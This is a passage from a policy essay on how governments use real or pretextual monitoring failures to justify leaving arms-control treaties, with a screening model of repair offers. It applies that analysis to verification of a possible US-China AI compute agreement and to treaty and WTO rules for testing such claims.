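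Russia's conduct after suspending the CFE Treaty is harder to interpret. In a statement published by the OSCE, Europe's main security organisation, Russia ruled out a massive build-up and said it did not plan to concentrate its weapons on its neighbours' borders. Eight months later it was at war with Georgia. The war does not prove that the promise was false when Russia made it, because the statement covered only "the current situation" and made later deployments depend on whether others showed restraint.

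Most of the signs suggest that Russia's complaints over New START were a pretext, but its later conduct was moderate. In February 2026, after the treaty had expired, Foreign Minister Lavrov told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty*. A government using the complaints as cover for a build-up would probably not have made that promise. Still, Russia may have wanted leverage over Ukraine and privacy for its bases, and it could pursue both without adding warheads. The promise was also easy to make because no inspector could check it.

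Russia's earlier conduct is more telling, because it agreed to extend the treaty in 2021 despite its complaint about the launch tubes. Sokov recalls that for years Moscow had made addressing its concerns about American conduct a condition for the extension, but dropped that condition in January 2020.

On the day the treaty expired, President Trump also claimed a violation, writing that it "is being grossly violated" and calling for a new one (DW, 2026). Russia's refusal of inspections was a real violation, but Trump raised it while turning down Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits.

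It can also help to look at how a government responds when a friend is responsible for a similar flaw. Sokov notes that Turkey restricted Open Skies flights over Cyprus much as Russia did near Georgia's breakaway regions, and Graef records that a dispute over Cyprus's membership interrupted the consultative commission's normal work from January 2011 to July 2013. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. Territorial disputes alone therefore did not drive Washington out of Open Skies, although a gap in coverage over Cyprus worried it less than one over Russia.

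### A model of the repair offer

A government with good lawyers can quickly write a specific complaint, whether or not it is sincere. Accepting a repair is harder to fake, because a government that wants to leave the agreement would then have to stay. A small screening model shows this. Screening means making an offer that different kinds of people or states will answer differently, and learning from the answer. Jason Davis, a political scientist, has used the idea to study trade rules, where governments must decide which industries to protect without full information. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any of the cases.

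Suppose a government values the treaty at V if the monitoring works, at F if the monitoring is flawed, and values being outside the treaty at X. Repairing the flaw costs it c, perhaps because it has to open more of its own sites in return. For a sincere complainant,

V − c > X > F

With V = 10, X = 6, F = 4 and c = 1, this government would rather repair the flaw (10 − 1 = 9) than leave (6), and would rather leave than live with the flaw (4).

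A pretextual complainant has X > V, for example 12 against 10. It would leave a treaty with perfect monitoring.

If nobody offers a repair, both governments leave and blame the monitoring, so an observer can't tell which is sincere. If the other side offers a repair that works, the sincere government accepts it, because it gets 9 by staying and 6 by leaving. The pretextual government refuses, because it gets 9 by staying and 12 by leaving. It could accept to look sincere, but it would then get 3 less than by leaving.

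Now suppose that leaving brings a penalty, such as sanctions or lost trade. If the monitoring already works, or if the other side pays for the repair, the pretextual government stays once the penalty is above 2, because 12 minus the penalty is then less than 10. If it has to pay for the repair itself, it stays only if the penalty is above 3. It may still resent staying and start looking for another complaint.

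The exit penalty can also trap a sincere government in a treaty whose monitoring does not work. If the other side offers no repair, that government gets a payoff of 4 by staying and 6 minus the penalty by leaving, so it will stay if the penalty is above 2. A flat penalty therefore punishes the wrong party whenever the flaw is real and the other side will not fix it. Penalizing only a government that has refused an adequate repair avoids this problem, because a sincere government accepts the repair.

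Economists and political scientists have studied penalties for escape more closely in trade than in arms control. Most trade agreements let a government protect an industry temporarily without leaving the agreement, usually in return for some compensation. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models governments that first bargain over this penalty and then trade repeatedly, while unforeseeable political shocks create pressure for protection at home. If the penalty is too low, governments use the escape constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they abandon the whole agreement when a severe shock comes. A government that accepts the penalty signals that it means to return to the rules.

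Withdrawing from an arms control treaty is much more drastic than using a trade agreement's escape clause, because the state does not normally come back. But Rosendorff and Milner also describe a practice that is relevant to treaty exits. Instead of using the escape clause, governments often accuse foreign exporters of selling unfairly, which lets them protect the same industry without compensating their trading partners. If states that blame the other side's conduct for leaving an arms control treaty face milder consequences than states that admit to changing their minds, more states will blame the other side.

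### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Real governments are less consistent than the two in the model. A sincere one may refuse a good repair out of anger or distrust, and a pretextual one may accept it because it fears embarrassment or because ministers who want to stay in the agreement win the argument. How strongly a refusal suggests pretext therefore depends on how much more often pretextual complainants refuse than sincere ones do.

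Suppose 200 governments complain, half sincerely and half as a pretext, and all receive an adequate repair offer. If 10 per cent of the sincere governments and 70 per cent of the pretextual ones refuse it, then 70 of the 80 refusals are pretextual. The chance that a government that refuses is using a pretext is therefore 87.5 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the offer.

Now suppose the repair is doubtful, so that 60 per cent of the sincere governments refuse it as well. Of the 130 refusals, 70 are then pretextual, or 54 per cent, so the observer has learned almost nothing. These percentages are also illustrative, but the gap does not depend on their exact values. A refusal is informative only if a sincere government would probably have accepted the repair.

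The conclusion also depends on how likely a pretext seemed beforehand. If an observer thinks that only one complainant in five is using a pretext, the same refusal of an adequate repair raises the chance of a pretext to about 64 per cent. An observer who already distrusts the complainant will reach a higher figure.

A government that accepts a repair may still have complained in bad faith. In the example with an adequate repair, 90 sincere and 30 pretextual governments accept, so a quarter of those that accept would have preferred to leave. Others may have complained only to get a better deal. A government that values the flawed treaty at 7, exit at 6 and the repaired treaty at 9 would stay even without a repair, but it gains if its threat to leave wins one.

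Most of the offers in the four cases were too weak for a refusal to prove much. Russia's neglect of the American assurances about visas and flight routes comes closest to refusing an adequate repair, but those assurances dealt only with travel and did not address the dispute over launch tubes. Sokov holds Washington's refusal to attend the 9M729 display against the United States, as part of a pattern of demanding that Russia admit violations and fix them on American terms. That pattern may have existed, but the display could not have settled the missile's range, so this refusal belongs with the 54 per cent.

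A second refusal of an adequate repair usually adds little evidence of a pretext, because refusals are seldom independent. A government that distrusts everything the other side proposes will refuse the second offer for the same reason as the first. If the two refusals were independent, they would raise the chance of a pretext to 98 per cent on the same figures.

### Offers that someone wants refused

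The model assumes that the party making the offer wants the other to accept it. According to an essay on Cold War arms talks published online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), however, both superpowers made public proposals that each knew the other could not accept, and the Soviet Union used such proposals to accuse Western governments of bad faith.

A state accused of obstruction has a reason to make a sham offer of access, since a refusal shifts the blame to the complainant. If 95 per cent of both sincere and pretextual complainants would refuse such an offer, a refusal does not change the odds of a pretext. An observer who mistakes the offer for an adequate one may wrongly conclude that there is an 87.5 per cent chance of a pretext. It helps to ask whether the offer gives access to the thing in dispute, and whether the state making it would accept the same terms in return.

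A genuine offer can also come too late. Sokov thinks Russia's concessions on the INF Treaty and Open Skies probably came after Washington had decided to leave. By then a government has told its allies and its public that it is leaving, so it would have to reverse itself to accept. This makes even a government with a sincere complaint more likely to refuse, so a late refusal is weaker evidence of pretext than an early one.

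### Who decides that a repair is adequate

NATO and Russia never agreed on whether the "parallel actions package" for the CFE Treaty would fix the problems Russia had raised. In March 2008 NATO stated that the package's measures together "address all of the concerns Russia has raised". Some of the terms were fairly concrete. NATO and Russia would urge all the parties to respect the adapted treaty's ceilings before it came into force, and would define "substantial combat forces", a phrase from a 1997 agreement in which NATO had said that it did not plan to station such forces permanently in new member states. A definition would have partly addressed Russia's complaint about American troops in Bulgaria and Romania.

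But the Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) had asked for the adapted CFE treaty "without artificial conditions", and NATO's offer still depended on Russian steps in Georgia and Moldova. The offer also gave no date for ratification, although Russia had asked for one. In *Russian Foreign Minister Spokesperson on NATO and the CFE Treaty* (2008), the ministry's spokesman, Andrei Nesterenko, described the package as concrete steps by Russia in exchange for "rather abstract promises" to consider its concerns. He added that Russia could judge for itself whether the proposals suited its security.

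Nesterenko was right about the flanks, where NATO promised only to listen, but less fair about the rest of the package. His claim that Russia should be the judge is a bigger problem. Letting either side judge whether a remedy is adequate settles the matter in advance, because the complainant can justify any refusal and the party making the offer can fault any refusal. An outsider can do a little better by comparing the offer with what the complainant had asked for beforehand. The package met some of Russia's June 2007 demands but not others, so Russia's refusal is weak evidence either way about whether its complaint was a pretext.

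Such a dispute can last for years because it may suit both sides. The Cold War essay suggests that Western governments found talks without agreement convenient because they never had to decide whether to trust the Soviet Union. After 2007, Russia no longer had to accept inspections, and NATO members did not have to ratify a treaty while Russian troops remained in Moldova.

### Mixed motives and divided governments

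The two governments in the model each have one clear preference, but few real governments do. Suppose the sincere government, which values exit at 6, also sees another advantage in leaving, such as freedom to build missiles against a third country. If that advantage is worth 2, exit is worth 8 and the government still accepts a repair that leaves it with 9. If the advantage is worth 5, exit is worth 11 and it refuses. The flaw does the same harm in both cases, and the government could give the same speech about it. Whether the complaint is a pretext depends on how much the government values the advantage it leaves out of the speech.

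The United States left the INF Treaty both because Russia's 9M729 missile violated it and because the treaty didn't limit China's missiles. If Russia had offered to scrap the 9M729, the American response would have shown how much the violation mattered compared with China, but Russia never made that offer.

Russia also had mixed motives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), its 2016 foreign policy concept left the treaty off the list of arms control agreements that Russia pledged to keep. SIPRI thought Russia had not been eager to clear up the ambiguity about the missile. It found American missile defences the most convincing explanation for the programme, and cited the Russian analyst Mikhail Barabanov, who suggested that Moscow might want to force Washington into wider talks. An accused state with such motives has little reason to offer an adequate repair, and the screening can't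 take place without an offer.

Mixed motives are normal in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often use negotiations to advance their own competitive aims "in the name of peace". A government that joined a treaty partly for advantage will probably leave partly for advantage too, so a search for its one true reason will fail.

A government may also be divided. In 2018 the State Department and the Pentagon, under Jim Mattis, disagreed about Open Skies, and Sokov adds that Congress had restricted money for treaty activities since 2014. Yet in early 2019 the administration approved Russia's newly equipped observation aircraft, little more than a year before it announced that Russian flights were a threat. An offer could not have revealed how much the United States valued staying in the treaty, because the government had no single view of that value.

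Washington might have answered an offer differently while Mattis was in office than in 2020. A refusal is therefore evidence of which officials were winning when the offer came, and it may be weak evidence of what the same government would have done two years earlier. Even if the accused state suspects a pretext, it has a practical reason to offer a repair early, because ministers who want to stay in the agreement can then tell their colleagues that the problem has a solution.

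## Why an AI agreement would have many real flaws to point to

The United States and China have no AI agreement that provides for inspections, so neither government can yet cite a monitoring failure as a reason to leave one. As of December 2026, they have a dialogue, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and a loose understanding about military AI. Researchers have proposed ways to verify stricter commitments, but every method would sometimes fail for innocent reasons, and a government that wanted an excuse to leave could choose among those failures.

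### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Washington issued no matching statement at first, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

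The two governments worded this differently, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both texts. The American text announces a new "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text describes a continuing dialogue on AI between the two countries. The difference may be only vocabulary, but a narrow reading of "super intelligence" would exclude most of the accidents that a channel for AI-related incidents would cover. The governments will have to agree on what counts as an incident before either can fairly accuse the other of hiding one.

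Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

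Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting he announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" may begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but not the second. A week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work,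 according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Military AI is also a hard place to start. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, because the devices move around and armies use them for secret purposes. The Shenzhen understanding provides for no monitoring, so neither side can complain that monitoring has failed or show that it is complying.

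### What an agreement with inspections might contain

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid repeating its training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

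Daley analyses a milder bargain, in which the two countries could train whatever they liked but would have to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical body monitor them. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing. The plan in Harack and colleagues could serve either kind of agreement. States would install verification devices in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre that could check sensitive work without revealing it.

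Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

### The proposed layers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups. Most proposals now combine some version of six layers: chip registries, observation of data centres, hardware attestation, re-running samples of declared work, inspections and whistleblowers.

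A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. That would show how much computing power a state has, but not what it does with it. Scher and colleagues consider tracking practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. New chips would be the easiest to track. Intelligence and police agencies would have to combine supply records, mandatory reports, power data and tips to find the chips already in use. Nobody has yet built such a registry across borders.

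The records would never balance exactly, because chips burn out, change hands and sit in warehouses, and clerks mistype serial numbers. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and cannot account for half a per cent of them, or 5,000. If each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern one, the missing chips could together reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Most of them would probably be broken, resold or miscounted. But a clerical error that would be trivial in a register of tanks could, in principle, conceal a violation in a register of chips.

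Trade policy would add another gap. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was building its own industry, according to AsiaOne. A registry that relied on American sales records would therefore miss a growing share of Chinese chips, which Washington could truthfully complain about. Beijing could complain just as fairly that a full list of its chips would help Washington enforce export controls.

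Observation of data centres is the most mature layer, because governments already have satellites, and large data centres need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to reveal only the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing and power. From outside, a data centre used to train a new model can look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Monitors inside the building would show more, and amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes network taps and power monitors among the tools engineers could develop. Observation also becomes less effective if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will happen so that their plan would still work if it did.

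Hardware attestation checks the computation more directly. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts up, it takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with that key. A remote inspector who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a genuine chip is running an approved program, but cannot tell what anyone is using the program for.

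Some commercial chips already attest to the software they are running, mainly to reassure customers who rent computers from somebody else. Under a treaty, the technique would have to be more secure, since the owner of the chips would be a state with laboratories and a motive to tamper with them. Researchers have published breaks of attested hardware. Compliant chips would also sometimes fail the check. A routine software update changes the software's fingerprint, and an honest operator would appear to be cheating until somebody added the new fingerprint to the approved list. China and the United States would also each have to trust keys that the other country's companies had put in their chips.

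Re-running samples tests whether a declared piece of work took place as described. The operator keeps tamper-evident records of the program, the data and some intermediate results. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on a computer that both sides trust. A match is good evidence that the operator did what it declared, but not evidence about any work it left undeclared.

When inspectors rerun an honest AI computation, the results do not always match, because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Inspectors must therefore accept some difference. If they allow too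 little, they get false alarms, and if they allow too much, a dishonest operator can get away with small changes.

Inspections are the most familiar layer of verification. Inspectors can do things that no remote system can, such as count chips, look at the cabling and check that nobody has removed a monitoring device, but they cannot see what the machines are calculating. Operators also have ordinary reasons to delay a visit, such as a power failure, a safety rule or another customer's confidential work in the same hall. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections, which a party requests at short notice when it suspects something, and these would raise such problems most often.

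Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a secret project that leaves no trace in the other layers. Scher and colleagues rely on them for the ban on dangerous research, since a few people with a new idea can do it without a data centre. The UN brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) recommends protections that let employees credibly confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Some informants will be mistaken or angry with their employer, and a few will be working for a foreign intelligence service. This layer would also reveal more in a country where employees can safely go to a court or a newspaper, so one party could truthfully call it unequal.

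### False alarms

An automated system could run more checks on AI chips in a morning than New START's inspectors made visits in twelve years, so even a small error rate would produce frequent false alarms.

Suppose the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, meaning that one check in a hundred wrongly signals a violation when the activity is compliant. The chance that 300 such checks all come out clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent:

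1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If an agreement involved 300 independent checks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a state that complied perfectly would have a 95 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm, and would set off three on average. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one alarm would fall to 26 per cent, but with ten times as many checks it would return to 95 per cent. The expected number of false alarms is the rate multiplied by the number of checks, and a treaty that relied on automatic monitoring would involve a very large number of checks.

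If violations were rare, most alarms would be false. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks, 10 of which involve real violations, and the system catches 90 per cent of violations but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where there is no violation. It would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so an alarm would have only an 8 per cent chance of being correct. If inspectors then checked every alarm using a separate method with the same error rates, about 8 correct alarms and 1 false one would remain, and the chance would rise to 89 per cent. However, the combined system would catch only 81 per cent of violations.

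This works only if the two methods fail for different reasons. One faulty software update could set off alarms on every chip of the same model, and a second check that used the same software would confirm them all. The 300 checks would then not be independent, so an operator might go a year with no alarms and then have hundreds in a day, which would look more suspicious than three spread over the year.

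The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is illustrative, and the parties would need a figure measured on ordinary work. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, engineers would need about 3,000 checks of compliant activity without a single false alarm, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 per cent. Daley wants such tests to include independent replication and confidence intervals, which state how uncertain a measured rate is. A new generation of chips or a major change in software could make the measurement useless, and the testers would have to start again.

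An agreed false-alarm rate would make a false alarm less useful as an excuse. If both governments expect about three false alarms in 300 checks, three alarms are no grounds for leaving. Twelve would be harder to dismiss, because if the checks were independent, chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 sets of 300 checks. Without an agreed rate, a government could present the first alarm as proof of cheating, or a run of false alarms as proof that the system was worthless.

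Using several layers of verification also gives opponents real flaws to point to. Suppose three layers miss a given violation 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 6 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). A minister could still announce, accurately, that one of the treaty's main tools misses half of all violations. Adding layers makes the treaty work better, but it also lets opponents make more true statements of this kind. Whether a flaw in one layer is material depends on how much it weakens the whole system, which is much harder to explain to a parliament.

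### Why excuses would be easier to find than with missiles

Russia's 9M729 missile had the same range throughout the years of dispute over whether it could fly 500 kilometres, whereas the technology monitored under an AI agreement would keep changing. Engineers would find faults in the monitoring software, fix them and sometimes introduce new ones, so a government would almost always have a real and recent flaw to cite.

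The agreement's limits would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ operations to become more capable, possibly much more capable, as developers improve their algorithms and data. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities after training if it spends more computing power on each answer. A state could keep to the limit and still build something the limit was meant to prevent. Russia complained in 2007 that the CFE Treaty, signed in 1990, no longer covered what mattered. With AI, the same complaint could become true in a year or two, even if every state had complied.

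A government that finds a flaw may also have good reason not to prove it. If it has discovered how to forge a chip's attestation, a public demonstration would show others how to do the same. It might also reveal how its spies learned that the other side was using this method. Washington had a similar problem with its evidence about the 9M729. A government that falsely claimed to have found a flaw could give the same reasons for withholding proof.

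Monitoring would also risk exposing secrets that governments and companies want to protect. One cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and the army. Daley explains that a monitor checking the cluster's training runs might want to know how many chips it has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory had followed the rules might show how often it ran experiments. The state would also have to worry that the other side could store the data and study them again with better AI.

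Monitoring needs what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that inspectors can learn whether a state complies without learning much else, and that the state can check what information they took. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that the approach would work against a hostile state. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. A state could therefore plausibly claim, from the day the agreement began, that monitoring was a cover for spying. That claim would be about as hard to test as Pompeo's charge that Russia used lawful Open Skies photographs to choose targets.

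These concerns make each other worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which makes them less certain that it complies. The other side then asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to use this cycle by proposing "killer amendments", engineering requirements that no monitoring system could meet. They could later cite the unmet requirements as a reason to withdraw. The laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers that carried out the monitoring would have their own reasons to dislike it. This would help the agreement's opponents, because a government could adopt the companies' complaints without having to invent any.

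The gain from leaving may also be larger. A hundred extra cruise missiles would not have given Russia control of Europe, but a government might believe that a few months' lead in AI would let it build systems that nobody else could catch up with. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The value of such a short lead depends on whether it lasts, which nobody knows. Daley argues that if a lead is durable, the leading state loses by giving warning and has little reason to accept monitoring.

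A government might join an agreement sincerely when the AI race looks even, then make a breakthrough and decide that the treaty is holding it back. Its analysts would by then have a list of real monitoring faults that it had tolerated. Russia's complaint about American launch tubes, which Moscow had set aside when it extended New START, had a similar history.

### Why some excuses would be easier to check

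Outsiders could never repeat Russia's missile tests, so for years they had to choose between one government's word and another's. They could check many claims about software themselves. If a government says that a monitoring program rejects honest work, it can hand over the program and the work for engineers in a third country to test. Universities and companies around the world also use the chips that an agreement would cover, so a fault in the chips' attestation would affect owners who have no stake in the treaty. Faults that appear only on one secret machine or once in a million runs would still be hard to confirm.

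Records help too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, the Chinese researcher Dong argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that others besides the developer can hold them. Cryptography can also prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. With such records, two governments that disagreed about an alarm in March could re-examine it in June. An inspector turned away from a gate, or a crew whose flight over an exercise was cancelled, has no such record.

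Dong's argument matters partly because of where it comes from. If Chinese and American experts recommend similar methods, neither government can easily dismiss them as the other side's invention. Developing the methods jointly would make that harder still. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He warns that there is not that much time with AI and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin in parallel in each country. A government that had tested a tool itself and accepted its error rate would have some difficulty claiming years later that the tool was unacceptable.

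Some repairs are also quick. Programmers can correct a faulty list of approved software in hours, and can often fix a program in days or weeks. A software patch doesn't need ratification by many parliaments or a troop withdrawal, as NATO's offer over the CFE Treaty did with Russian forces in Moldova, and both sides can test it before committing to anything. A patch is therefore a better repair offer than most of those in the four treaty cases, and observers could learn more from a refusal.

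Flaws in the chips themselves are slower to fix. If the fault is in the circuitry and no software can work around it, the owners may have to replace the chips, which could take years and cost billions of dollars. A government could reasonably refuse to wait that long, so its refusal would be weak evidence of its motives. Other layers of verification, such as more inspections, might cover the gap in the meantime, but more inspections would bring inspectors closer to the secrets the chips were supposed to protect.

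Outside engineers cannot test claims about secret places or secret uses, such as an allegation that the other side has an undeclared data centre inside a mountain or that an inspector passed a laboratory's plans to a competitor. A government that wanted an excuse to leave and had good advisers would probably choose a claim of this kind over a software fault, which engineers could try to reproduce.

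## Treaty rules that would test a claim of failure

None of the four treaties gave anyone the power to judge whether a complaint about monitoring was genuine. Two other arms control treaties come closer by letting a council penalise a state that demands an inspection in bad faith. Trade law has gone further, with World Trade Organization (WTO) panels since 2019 reviewing governments' claims that national security excused them from trade rules. No treaty has a rule of this kind for a claim that monitoring has failed, but an AI agreement could borrow from those two treaties and from trade law.

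### Inspection requests in bad faith

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. If the answer does not satisfy the party that asked, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, may have a group of experts examine the evidence. The suspecting party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in the other country, on as little as 12 hours' notice.

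Such a broad right is open to abuse. A government could ask to search a rival's missile factory for nerve gas when it really wanted to see the missiles. The Council therefore has 12 hours to stop a request that it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Stopping a request takes the votes of three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31, and the two states concerned cannot take part. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. Afterwards the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right, and may make that state pay some of the cost.

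The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996, text from the Centre for International Law) reverses the default. An inspection takes place only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours, so 22 members can block it by doing nothing. The request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or from the state's own satellites and similar means. The penalties for a frivolous or abusive request are also heavier. The Council can charge the state for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

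The test-ban treaty also has rules for handling complaints that inspectors are spying. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but it may not use that right to hide a nuclear test. If it restricts access, it must try to show its compliance in some other way. The inspectors' report must describe how much access they got. Before the report circulates, the inspected state has 48 hours to point out any information it thinks should stay inside the organisation. Rules like these would have left a useful record in several of the disputes over New START and Iraq.

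It is hard to choose between the two defaults for an AI agreement. Operators can wipe a computer much faster than they can clean up a chemical plant, which favours the chemical rule, under which inspectors set out unless a large majority objects. But inspecting a data centre may expose more secrets than inspecting the site of a suspected underground test, which favours the test-ban rule. An AI agreement could reasonably combine the chemical treaty's default with the test-ban treaty's penalties, so that an accuser gets its inspection quickly but is penalised if the request was abusive.

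Neither rule has been used. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. No state has publicly demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, so its Council has never had to vote on whether a request was abusive. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

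Parties do use the convention's milder steps. According to Sputnik, the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November 2026 that some of them had asked for explanations under Article IX about reports of chemical weapons in Sudan. The organisation has also prepared for the stronger step, a challenge inspection. OPCW (2025) records several requests from the members' review conferences that its staff be ready to carry one out.

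But readiness depends on money that members can withhold. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The organisation might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A government that expected an unwelcome finding could weaken a reviewing body by withholding its dues, without contesting the body's authority.

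These rules also do not cover withdrawal. Under the test-ban treaty's usual exit clause, a departing state would give the Executive Council and others six months' notice and state its reasons. The Council could penalise a state for a frivolous inspection request, but the treaty gives it no express power to review whether a state's reasons for leaving are frivolous.

### A security claim before a trade panel

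Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, is a similar escape clause. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". For decades nobody asked a panel to decide who judges whether the clause applies. Then Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods passing through Russia to other countries. Russia cited the clause and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision.

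The panel disagreed in April 2019. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, calls this the first discussion of the security exception in a WTO report. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, reproduces the main paragraphs. The words "which it considers" give a government wide discretion over what is necessary, but a panel can decide, as a question of fact, whether there was an emergency. The panel defined an emergency broadly, to include armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability around a state. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met that definition since 2014.

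The panel then held that good faith bars a government from relabeling an ordinary trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. The government has to describe its security interests well enough to show that they are real, and the further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the description must be. The measure must also not be implausible as a way of protecting those interests. The panel found that Russia met all of these requirements, and Russia won the case.

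A pretext could easily pass this test, because a panel decides only whether the stated reason could explain the measure, not whether it was the real reason. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the dispute, found obvious economic motives for the transit restrictions and questioned whether they were plausible as security measures. Russia may have had both economic and security motives.

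Still, some governments have failed the test. In June 2020 a panel ruled on Saudi Arabia's refusal to act against beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster. Saudi Arabia had cited its security interests, but the panel found them so remote from the refusal that the claim lacked even minimum plausibility, according to *Saudi Arabia Found in Breach of World Trade Organization Obligations*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office. Qatar brought the case, so its summary is partisan, but IRIS Legal Observations' *WTO*, a neutral account, also reports that the panel found violations and that an appeal followed. In December 2022 four panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were security measures, because the United States had not imposed them in an emergency of the required kind.

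If the same test had applied to arms control, it would have caught only some of the claims in the earlier cases. In August 2022 Russia was at war, so it could have shown an emergency, but it would have had trouble explaining how closing missile fields in Siberia to inspectors protected it from Ukraine. The American charge that Russia was using Open Skies photographs to choose targets would probably have failed for lack of detail, since the two countries were not in armed conflict and Washington would not describe its evidence. The American complaint about obstructed flights would have passed because Russia had obstructed flights, even though Washington would probably have left the treaty anyway.

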